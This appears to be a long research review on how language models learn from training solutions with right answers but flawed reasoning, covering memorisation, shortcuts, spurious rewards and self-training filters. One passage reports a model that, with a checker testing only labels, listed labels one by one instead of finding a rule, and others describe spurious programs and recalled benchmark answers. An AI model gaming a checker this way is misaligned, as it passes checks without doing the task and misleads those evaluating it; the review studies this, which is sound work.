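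The missing cases are the choices with only one mathematics course and two of the three other courses. There are three with algebra and three with geometry, so the total is correct. With n other courses instead of three, the right answer would be n², but the model's method would give 3n. The two agree only for n = 3. If music were added to the list, the right answer would be 16, but the method would give 12.

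On Premise 3, Wang and colleagues say that a model trained on a flawed solution like this mostly learns the answer.

### Four meanings of "learning the answer"

The model could memorise the answer and output 9 when given this problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as reproducing text seen before almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording changes very little.

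The model could instead learn a shortcut, a rule that works on a class of problems but is not valid in general. For example, tripling the number of other courses gives the right answer whenever a problem of this form has three other courses.

The model could also learn a false step, such as counting overlapping cases as if they were separate, and repeat it in other counting problems. Or it could learn to skip the derivation, as in the solution with seven headings and no calculation.

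| What the model learns | New problems | Altered versions of the training problem | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored answer | Neither helps nor harms | The model repeats the old answer | Can be valid until the stored answer appears |
| A shortcut | Right within the class, wrong outside it | Wrong if the change breaks the condition that made it work | Invalid in the same way each time |
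| A false step | More errors wherever the step affects the result | Wrong if the step now matters | The same error in otherwise valid work |
| Skipping the derivation | Right only if the model can find the answer without writing out the work | Same as for new problems | Missing or too vague to check |

Better accuracy on new problems is evidence that the model has not just memorized answers, unless it saw those problems in earlier training. It is not evidence that the model has avoided learning shortcuts, and it gives little evidence about whether the written steps are correct.

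*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to detect memorized answers by editing a problem in two ways. Paraphrasing the problem should not affect a model that works out its answer, but it may prevent a model from recalling a memorized one. Slightly changing the problem's meaning should change a worked-out answer, but a model that relies on recall will often repeat the original answer.

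### Spurious programs

Shortcuts are easiest to identify when the solution is a program, because anyone can run it on different data. In the 2010s, researchers trained models to write short programs that answered questions about tables, and rewarded any program that returned the right answer.

Suppose the question is which country won the most silver medals. Norway is in the first row of the table and has the most gold, silver and total medals. A program that finds the largest number in the silver column returns Norway, but so does one that uses the gold column or one that takes the first row. If Sweden's silver count rises above Norway's, only the program that uses the silver column is still right.

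Guu and colleagues (2017) and Agarwal and colleagues (2019) called the other programs spurious. Guu and colleagues pointed out that standard training gives the largest updates to rewarded programs to which the model already assigns high probability. A spurious program that the model finds early can therefore crowd out the correct one. They addressed this by exploring more programs and spreading the updates more evenly. Agarwal and colleagues added a learned reward, chosen to improve accuracy on held-out questions.

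Whether a model keeps using a spurious program depends on the rest of the training data. A program that reads the gold column to answer questions about silver fails on many tables, and each failure counts against it. A program that takes the first row is more dangerous, because many tables list the winner first, so it often gives the right answer.

Language models can learn similar shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must find a rule that explains a set of labels, but the checker tests only the labels. After training with this checker, one model listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

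### Signs of stored answers

*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known problems so that a different quantity must be found, and finds that models sometimes give the answer to the original problem. In one example, a model correctly derived the new answer, −1, but then rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative. It wrote 100 − |−1| = 20, although the correct result is 99, and gave the original answer, 20. Such errors seemed less common on newer benchmarks, as one would expect if the models had seen the older problems in training.

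In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan and colleagues tested whether flawed positives could come from memorized answers. They took their 4-billion-parameter model, which had been rewarded for correct final answers, and told it to give only a final answer without reasoning. They then searched its most probable outputs to collect 64 candidate answers per problem. The correct answer was among the candidates for 33% to 73% of the samples, depending on the benchmark.

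The figure was 83% for miracle steps, where the right result appears without a derivation, and 63% for other flawed positives. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model recalls the answer in these cases but fails to derive it, though they note that the result is only a correlation.

Recall is only one explanation. With 64 attempts, a model can also guess many answers that are small whole numbers, and it may work out others without writing anything down. The probe also doesn't show when the model learned the answers. Testing whether training on flawed positives stored them would require running the same probe before and after that training.

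### How imitation can strengthen a false step

Setlur, Garg and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on many of its own solutions with right answers (*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, 2024). They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This model then wrote its own solutions to the same problems, and they trained on the ones with right answers.

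At first, training on the model's own solutions was as effective as doubling the number of problems with solutions from the larger models. But when the researchers kept the problems fixed and increased the number of solutions from 10,000 to 128,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it got worse.

Setlur and colleagues attribute this to false or irrelevant steps that the answer check had accepted. Imitation trains the model to predict each step from the ones before it. If a solution contains a false step followed by a valid one, the model learns to predict the valid step after the false one. That sequence may have led to the right answer on the training problem by chance. On a new problem, the model may write the false step again and fail to recover from it.

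Researchers tested the effect of flawed reasoning by inserting false steps into solutions that still ended in the right answer. They used steps from which the model usually went on to a wrong answer. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had written them. This is direct evidence that training on flawed solutions with right answers can lower accuracy on new problems. However, flaws that occur naturally may do less damage, because the researchers chose these steps for their tendency to cause failure.

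Failed solutions helped to undo the damage because they show which steps tend to lead to wrong answers. Let Q_i be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from step i. The advantage of that step is

A_i = Q_i − Q_(i−1).

In one of their examples, 4 apples and 3 pears cost $25, and 7 apples and 6 pears cost $49. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives the price of an apple, $1. Adding the two equations is also valid, but it doesn't bring the model closer to either price. Suppose the model's chance of solving the problem is 60% before either step, 90% after doubling and 30% after adding. The advantage of a step is the change in that chance, so it is +0.3 for doubling and −0.3 for adding.

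Setlur and colleagues trained the model to prefer good steps over steps that led to failure. This raised the accuracy of the model with the planted steps by more than 6 points. With ordinary data, it worked as well as having eight times as many problems. Pairing whole right solutions with whole wrong ones did not help, because that also rewards any false steps in the right solutions.

Like a plain answer reward, the method does little to remove a false step that does not affect the answer. A false step also appears to have a high advantage if the model has already learned to reach right answers through it. Setlur and colleagues found that their method no longer helped a model they had overtrained on a simple path-finding task.

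### When the model fits the answer key too easily

If a model has stored answers, its reward on the training problems should rise quickly during reinforcement learning, without a matching rise in accuracy on new problems. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

Researchers trained several models with GRPO on only eight mathematics problems. They recorded when the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, which they call saturation, and how much accuracy on other problems had improved by then.

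| Model | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points |

Llama fitted the eight problems fastest but improved least on other problems. It still gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, so it did more than memorize answers.

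A second experiment used up to 2,048 problems and replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics when 70% of the answers were replaced, while Llama's results got worse once 50% or more were replaced. Yet Llama's training reward rose at almost the same rate whether the reference answers were right or wrong. A model learning to solve the problems should have found the wrong answers harder to match, because no valid derivation leads to them. This suggests that Llama was largely learning the answers themselves.

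A judge model also checked whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, which Rahman and colleagues call faithfulness. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's right answers than Qwen's were faithful. The difference was less clear elsewhere. In science, nearly all the models' right answers were faithful, yet Llama still improved less on new problems. Low faithfulness is therefore a good explanation of Llama's results in mathematics, but not of all its failures.

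Rahman and colleagues then tried to fix the problem before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 43,500 problems, with either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions. With eight training problems, only the version trained on reasoning traces improved substantially. Its reasoning also supported its answers more often, and its reward took longer to saturate. Extra training on mathematical text strengthened the effect.

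This shows that a model's earlier training affects whether it learns answers or methods. The result does not isolate the effect of sound reasoning, because the traces contained about four times as much text and also taught the model to reason at length. The researchers selected the traces by their final answers, so some probably also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

### Learning a task without useful reasoning

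In Yu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, answer rewards often made the written reasoning less useful. One of their 40 tasks asks for the result of several operations on a matrix (a grid of numbers). Accuracy improved, but the reasoning shrank to a general plan that left out the intermediate matrices.

On 18 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning had almost no influence on the answer by the end of training. The model trained to answer directly was about 5 points better than the one trained with reasoning on tasks where the reasoning was neither influential nor informative, and 18 points worse on the other tasks.

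These results fit the last of the four meanings, skipping the derivation. The model could solve new puzzles of the same kind, so it had not just stored answers. Skipping the derivation did little harm to its performance on tasks it could do without written work.

Flawed reasoning may have prevented the model from learning a better method. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, for eight tasks where its reasoning was nearly useless. After reinforcement learning, accuracy reached about 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces, compared with about 30% without traces. But the traces also taught the model new ways to solve the puzzles. When the researchers instead added a reward for reasoning that influenced or explained the answer, the reasoning improved but accuracy stayed about the same.

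### Training on wrong reasoning in the right form

The clearest evidence against premise 3 comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 grids. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search for the path, and the path itself. The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step.

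The researchers then replaced each maze's search record with one from a different maze but kept the correct path. Every example became an extreme flawed positive, with a right answer and reasoning unrelated to the problem.

| Training data | Correct paths on new mazes | Valid search records among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | None written |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
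| Search records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on irrelevant records solved new mazes at least as well as the one trained on correct records. On a different type of maze, it scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the other model. It had not just memorized answers, even though every search record it wrote was invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the records matters more than their meaning. Alternatively, writing extra text may give the model room for calculations that the text does not describe.

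With 50,000 examples, replacing a small share of the correct records with records from other mazes lowered accuracy, which recovered only when most of the records came from other mazes. This result may be more relevant than the one for unmixed data, because self-improvement loops normally produce a mixture of sound and flawed solutions.

Rewarding correct answers did not reliably make the search records more valid. After GRPO, the model trained on correct records of the second type of maze found 89.1% of paths, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the first type, validity stayed around 98%.

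These small models wrote formal search records, but Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Irrelevant reasoning should do more harm in ordinary mathematics, where later steps often use the results of earlier ones.

Chandra and colleagues' experiments with natural language suggest that it does. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on solutions from different sources to the same competition problems.

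| Training data | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Human-written solutions | 17% |
| Model-written solutions with right answers | 23% |
| Model-written solutions with wrong answers | 19% |
| Right answers, with 25% of solutions replaced by thoroughly flawed ones | 18% |
| The same, with 50% replaced | 14% |
| The same, with 75% replaced | 12% |
| Only thoroughly flawed solutions | 8% |

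Training on ordinary model-written solutions with wrong answers helped more than training on human solutions. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons: a model learns more easily from text written by a similar model, and many of the wrong solutions contained mostly valid steps. They read ten solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with right answers, and four were fundamentally flawed. These samples are tiny, but they show why the final answer is a poor guide to what a model learns from a solution.

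The thoroughly flawed solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas, and accuracy fell steadily as their share increased. They also had wrong answers, so they were not flawed positives. Still, the result shows that a solution's content can reduce accuracy even when its form is familiar. On Countdown, a game that requires an exact sequence of arithmetic operations, training on solutions with right answers was also about twice as effective as training on those with wrong answers.

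*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found a similar contrast when training a 32-billion-parameter model on long reasoning traces. Wrong numbers and wrong answers had little effect on the model's performance, but missing, added or reordered steps hurt it badly. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work by Havrilla and Iyer that distinguishes isolated mistakes, which do little harm, from errors that corrupt every later step. By that standard, the wrong decimal in the cube-root solution is probably harmless, but a solution that skips the derivation may do harm.

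### Random and format-only rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
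| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The effect depended heavily on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

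Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of often writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Its answers were roughly twice as accurate when it wrote code. Training with any of the rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to around 90% or more. Making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 28.6 points.

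Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of the clipping rule in GRPO, which stops an update once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, but can fall only to 0.72 before the update stops. Random rewards therefore tend to favour tokens that are already very likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared and results varied by chance from run to run.

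Another explanation is that the model recalls benchmark answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against recall because its training problems do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. That does not rule out recall on the test problems, and the paper acknowledges that others have found signs of contamination in MATH-500. However, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B remained accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which recall alone cannot explain.

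*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further by replacing the problems with random tokens. One condition kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, while the other used only the random tokens. Training with random rewards had very different effects in the two conditions. The paper concludes that the instruction alone can elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. Neither prompt contained a problem, so the model could not have been learning answers.

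Rewarding only the style of reasoning can also improve a model's accuracy. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to", without checking the answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 70.2%, compared with 75.9% for training with correct rewards. Accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer.

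Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy. They argue that solutions with wrong answers can contain reasoning worth rewarding. This may be true, but the theory of Rad and colleagues would predict the result anyway, because most of the rewards were still correct. When Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise, collapsing at 30% according to Gupta and Joshi.

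These experiments weaken the claim that a model mainly learns answers from flawed solutions. If training mostly brings out abilities that the model already has, a flawed solution written in a useful style may do this almost as well as a sound one. The experiments also make it harder to show that flawed solutions are harmless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points when its rewards were set by coin tosses, so an improvement after training on flawed data does not show that the model learned anything from the data. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that such gains need not reflect an improvement in capability. Comparisons of flawed with sound data are therefore more convincing when they include more than one model family.

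## Experiments that remove flawed solutions from self-training data

Premise 4 is that a self-improvement loop would gain more if its training data contained fewer flawed positives. Since 2022, researchers have tested this on loops that train by imitation, mostly by comparing an answer check with a stricter filter. The stricter filter has usually led to better results, but it has also usually changed other properties of the data besides the number of flaws.

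### An early comparison of selection methods

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K. In each of up to five rounds, the model generated 96 candidates per problem and was then trained to imitate the ones they selected. They selected candidates by whether the final answer was correct, by the score of an outcome reward model, or by a process reward model trained on human labels, which picked the best of 96 candidates at every step.

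The experiments measured wrong answers and wrong reasoning separately. For each model, human raters read solutions that reached the right answer on 200 problems and looked for major mistakes. The last two columns of the table describe solutions that a reward model picked from 96 candidates at test time.

| Start | Selection of training solutions | Wrong answers, one solution per problem | Wrong answers, best of 96 | Flawed among right answers, best of 96 |
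|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Right answer | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | Outcome reward model | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Right answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

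Selecting solutions with the outcome reward model gave better results than selecting those with the right answer. The comparison is cleaner for the models that started from human solutions, because for them both methods added about one solution per problem in each round. This loop resembles the one Wang and colleagues criticise, but here the reward model improved the training data.

It is less clear that the improvement came from removing flaws. The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is an average across two raters. Counting only flaws that both raters marked, the figures are 2.1% and 2.6%. The process reward model selected directly for valid steps, but single solutions from the resulting model were wrong almost as often as those from the model trained with answer selection. On pre-algebra problems from another dataset, where bad reasoning habits should have caused more errors, all the models had error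 rates of 60% to 70%, with no visible trend by type of training.

Uesato and colleagues also found that their outcome reward model had partly learned to judge reasoning, although its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its verdict on a step matched the human label for the steps so far 85% of the time, but matched its own training label only 77% of the time. One possible reason is that a failed solution often begins with valid steps, which don't reveal the later mistake. But the result was similar for the final step alone, where no later mistake is possible. The researchers suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may depend on the subject, because invalid steps seldom lead to the right answer in GSM8K. Where they often do, as in multiple-choice questions, training on final answers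 does less to teach a reward model to track the steps.

One example asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by saying that "there are 2 days in a day". A program that checks only the arithmetic would accept this solution.

### Five rounds with mechanical step checks

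Zhang's 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, introduced earlier for its answer-check arm, is the most direct test of premise 4 in a loop that runs for several rounds. The stricter arm, called Verified Self-Improvement, kept a solution only if it passed four checks:

1. The final answer matches the answer key.
2. At least 80% of the equations that a program can extract, such as 9 × 5 = 45, are correct.
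3. No named quantity changes by more than half between two mentions that are more than two steps apart.
4. Counts are whole and not negative, and parts add up to their total where the program can detect this.

In the first round, the checks rejected about 34% of the 46,836 solutions with right answers, leaving 30,983. Other arms kept every solution with a right answer, every solution with the model's most common answer, or one random solution per problem.

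| Solutions kept | Number in round 1 | GSM8K after round 1 | GSM8K after round 5 | MATH-500 after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 80.5% | 80.5% | 45.5% |
| One at random per problem | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Right answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| All four checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

Accuracy with the answer check peaked at 86.6% in the third round and then declined, whereas accuracy with all four checks rose in every round. Premise 4 predicts this pattern, and the final gap of 5.2 points is well above the 1 to 2 points by which Zhang's evaluations varied. The stricter filter used a third less data, so the amount of data does not explain its lead over the answer check. Having less data could explain part of the decline in the arm with random solutions, which had less than a sixth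 as many.

Both filters chose from the same solutions only in the first round, when removing a third of them lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The benefit appeared only in later rounds, when each arm trained on the output of its own previous model. This is consistent with errors accumulating over rounds, but any other difference between the two filters would also accumulate.

Filtering by answer alone barely changed the share of flawed solutions among those with right answers. In the first round, 15.9% of them failed the arithmetic check, and after five rounds 15.3% did. This agrees with the earlier calculation that imitation with only an answer check leaves the ratio of flawed to sound solutions unchanged. Filtering with all four checks reduced the share to 9.1%, although the program that measured this had also selected the training data.

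Zhang also trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred solution in a pair more likely relative to the other. Each of the 4,426 pairs contained two solutions with right answers, one that passed the step checks and one that failed them. Accuracy after five rounds was 91.2%, too close to 91.0% to count as a gain.

### What the step checks miss and what they wrongly reject

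The four checks are fixed rules, not a learned reward model, and they measure soundness only roughly. A solution with five equations passes the arithmetic check with one wrong, while a solution with four must have them all right. About 22% of the first-round solutions with right answers contained no equation the program could extract, and these passed the arithmetic check automatically. The face-mask solution would probably pass all four checks.

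The third check can reject sound solutions. If a solution states "remaining = 50", does several steps of valid subtraction, and then states "remaining = 12", the check rejects it because the value has changed by 76%. The check rejected 12.8% of the solutions with right answers. After reading 100 rejected solutions, Zhang estimated false rejections at 1.8% to 3.5%. Those percentages are too small and too precise to be shares of the 100. If they are shares of all solutions with right answers, between a sixth and a fifth of the solutions rejected for arithmetic were sound.

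The three step checks also seem to detect unrelated things. If the checks were independent, 67.3% of right answers would pass all three, and about 66% did. A solution that failed one check was therefore no more likely than others to fail another, which is surprising if failures come from careless reasoning or hard problems.

Some of the gain may come from changes in how the model writes. After five rounds with all four checks, the share of right answers with no extractable equation had fallen from 22% to 12%. The arithmetic check should have raised this share, because solutions without equations always pass it. The test also cut the model off at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. Long solutions have more chances to fail a check, so the stricter filter may have taught the model to write shorter solutions that fit within the limit.

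The MATH-500 results also call for caution, because differences of about 2 points on that test have causes other than the number of flaws. Keeping solutions with the most common answer lets in wrong answers as well as flawed positives, yet it led to a score of 48.0%, against 46.2% for keeping solutions with right answers. After the first two rounds, it led to a higher score than the four checks did.

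### Separating flaws from the mix of data

Filtering out flawed solutions also changes how much the model trains on each problem. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to each of two problems. On the easy problem, all eight answers are right, but one solution has flawed reasoning. On the hard problem, three answers are right, but two of those three solutions have flawed reasoning. An answer check keeps eleven solutions, 27% of them for the hard problem, while a perfect soundness filter keeps eight, 12.5% of them for the hard problem.

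A simple control would separate the two effects. For each problem, the control set would contain as many solutions as pass the step checks, drawn at random from all the solutions with right answers. The control and filtered sets would then have the same number of solutions to each problem and differ mainly in how often the reasoning is sound. Matching the lengths of the solutions would remove another difference. Problems with no passing solution would be missing from both sets, and a third run could include them to measure the effect of dropping them. Zhang did not include this control, and the experiment covers one small model and one training set.

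The effect of removing solutions with wrong answers can depend on how hard the training problems are. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared training sets of 31,600 solutions, one with only right answers and one with right and wrong answers mixed. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was nearly the same, at 32.3% with only right answers and 32.5% with the mixed set. But removing wrong answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 4.8 points when the training problems were easy and lowered it by 1.7 points when they were hard. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gives a likely reason. Keeping only right answers reduced its 1,000 solutions to 421 and removed mostly long attempts at hard problems, so the standard deviation of solution length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

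Other results vary just as widely. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that none of the many answer filters tried for the OpenThoughts3 dataset was clearly better than keeping every answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), adding solutions with wrong answers harmed general reasoning no more than adding the same number with right answers. By contrast, *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained a model on 1,181 of its own attempts at long tasks for software agents, and the model's average score was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without. Filtering may have helped more here because one bad attempt at a long task can contain many bad actions.

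These filters removed wrong answers rather than right answers with flawed reasoning. If removing wrong answers sometimes doesn't help, removing flawed right answers may not help either. Some developers also use filters that shift the mix further towards easy problems. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours queries where the model's four attempts agree, to avoid lucky guesses, and attempts agree most often on easy queries.

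### Selection by a learned signal

Other loops estimate the quality of the reasoning without fixed rules. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) used a tree search, which explores several continuations of a partial solution and follows the most promising. In *K-STaR* (AAAI 2026), Li and Zhang looked at which facts and rules each step uses. Both papers state that flawed positives limit what self-training can achieve. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used the model's own confidence in its reasoning.

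| Loop | Solutions favoured in training | Baseline | Average gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues | Right answers found by tree search | Right answers from ordinary sampling | 2.2, 2.3 and 2.6 points for three models |
| Li and Zhang | Right answers that use common facts and rules | Right answers without this ranking | 5.6 points |
| Jang and colleagues | Solutions whose reasoning the model rates as correct | Solutions with the majority answer | 1.0 and 1.2 points for two models |

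In the tree search, a process reward model estimates the value v of each partial solution, from 0 to 1. Its training labels come from this rule:

v_k = max(v_(k−1) + w_k, 0), where w_k = ± (1 − v_(k−1)) / (m_k + 1).

Here m_k is the number of steps still needed to reach the right answer. The sign is positive if step k can lead to the right answer in the search tree and negative otherwise. A three-step solution with the right answer has values of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is a dead end, the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. A three-step flawed positive also gets 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because these labels, like those from sampled continuations, don't detect wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer.

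The gains in the table are averages over three tests, and most of the improvement comes from two small tests of science and other subjects. On MATH, which tests the main subject of the training problems, the tree-search loop beat the answer-check loop by only 0.8 and 0.5 points for two models and trailed it by 2.0 points for the third. The search also changes which solutions the model writes, so even a large gain would not show the effect of the filter alone.

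Li and Zhang had the model list the facts and rules that a problem requires, such as adding regular pay and overtime pay. For each problem, the model wrote five lists and ten solutions from each list, marking which items each step used. Li and Zhang kept the list that most often led to the right answer and took the solutions from it that reached that answer. They ranked these solutions by how common their items and the transitions between items were in the group, then trained the model on up to three per problem. This ranking favors typical solutions, so if most of the group used the same invalid shortcut, solutions with that shortcut would rank highest. Over five rounds on a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 78.6%, with only 0.5 points of that gain in the last two rounds, while the share of near-duplicate solutions rose from 0% to 42%.

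They also tested a process reward model, which is closer to the pipeline that Wang and colleagues discuss. Adding it to two loops with an answer check raised the average accuracy of a Llama model by 3.6 and 1.9 points, and that of a Mistral model by 3.5 and 3.4. The reward model was trained on sampled continuations, like the one described earlier that missed nearly all flawed positives. If it performed similarly, it removed few flawed positives, and most of the gain came from favoring solutions for some other reason, perhaps because they were clear or conventional.

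Jang and colleagues asked the model whether its reasoning was correct and used the probability of "true" as a score. They combined this with a similar score for the answer and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two solutions. The gains over majority voting came mostly from multiple-choice questions, and neither model gained on the hardest MATH problems. Confidence also rose more than reasoning improved. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the Llama model's average confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of its solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini judged to have correct reasoning rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%.

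A further experiment used the true answers and is more informative about premise 4.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Right answers on ARC-Challenge | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Prefer right answers | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| Prefer right answers with confident reasoning | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Training on answers alone improved the answers but made the reasoning worse. Adding the confidence score repaired the reasoning but raised answer accuracy by only 0.9 points, or about ten questions. The gain was probably small because the answer-trained model had begun to discuss every option and made mistakes about options it correctly rejected. In one solution, it chose 0°C as the freezing point of water but called 32°F a boiling point.

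The same judge found almost no flawed positives in the Llama model's GSM8K solutions, where 84.2% had right answers and the same share had correct reasoning. Zhang's checks rejected a third of the solutions with right answers on the same benchmark. The models differ and o4-mini may have been lenient, but a gap this large suggests that many of the rejected solutions were sound.

### Comparisons on a fixed set of problems

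Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, came close to the control that Zhang's experiment lacks. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on a fixed set of its own right solutions to past AIME problems and changed only how much each solution counted. If a problem has m right solutions with scores q_1, …, q_m, solution i has the weight

w_i = m · exp(αq_i) / Σ_j exp(αq_j),

where α sets how strongly the score matters. With α = 1, two solutions with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have weights of 1.38 and 0.62. The weights for each problem always add up to m, so the balance between easy and hard problems stays the same.

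One experiment tested two scores for selecting solutions, both computed from the model's own word probabilities. The first favours solutions that the model wrote with high confidence. The second favours solutions in which the model's uncertainty varies over the whole text but changes smoothly from one part to the next. A separate judge model compared the solutions selected by each score with randomly chosen correct solutions. Those selected for confidence won more often than they lost, by 13.2 percentage points. Those selected for smooth changes in uncertainty were less repetitive, but they lost more often than they won, by 7.7 points.

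Weighting by smoothness nevertheless raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests by 1.9 points over equal weights (95% interval 0.4 to 3.4). In a related experiment with majority-vote rewards, the two scores helped about equally. Choosing among solutions with right answers can therefore improve self-training even when the chosen reasoning is no sounder. This makes a filter's success, including in Zhang's experiment, weaker evidence that flawed reasoning harms training.

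Another approach is to build both flawed and sound solutions to the same problems. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to interpret reasoning traces, describes an experiment with questions that split into smaller questions, so that a program could check each step. All the models were trained on right answers, and those trained with wrong steps did better than those trained with correct steps. As in the maze experiment, the models learned the task without learning valid steps, so the soundness of the steps did not limit the gain.

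Planted errors in ordinary arithmetic, by contrast, lowered accuracy. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, altered human-written GSM8K solutions in 360 ways and trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to imitate each version. A third of the versions combined wrong steps with the right answer, so these were flawed positives. The rest had wrong answers, with either wrong or correct steps. The model solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts when trained on unaltered solutions, and an average of 13.8% when every training solution contained an error. That average covers all three kinds of error, so it doesn't show how much harm the flawed positives did by themselves.

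The researchers then trained every version further with GRPO and an answer check. Accuracy rose to about 60% regardless of what the model had imitated, and the worst of the 360 versions finished only 1.8 points below the one that started from sound solutions. Eight three-line examples with wrong sums, which taught little except the layout of a solution, led to 69.3% accuracy. The problems were easy and the model was very small, but many developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning. For them, flaws in the imitated solutions may matter less than the flaws that the later reward accepts.

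## Experiments that penalise flawed solutions in reinforcement learning

Filtering out flawed solutions also changes how much training data is left and which problems it comes from. Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test of premise 4 because researchers can keep every solution and change only the reward for the flawed ones. Ding and colleagues made this comparison using Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO).

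They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO-Math problems with an ordinary answer check. Accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. A separate measurement suggests that this share should have fallen. Ding and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model solved them, and found that flawed positives were most common on problems it rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. As a model improves, problems move from the first group to the second.

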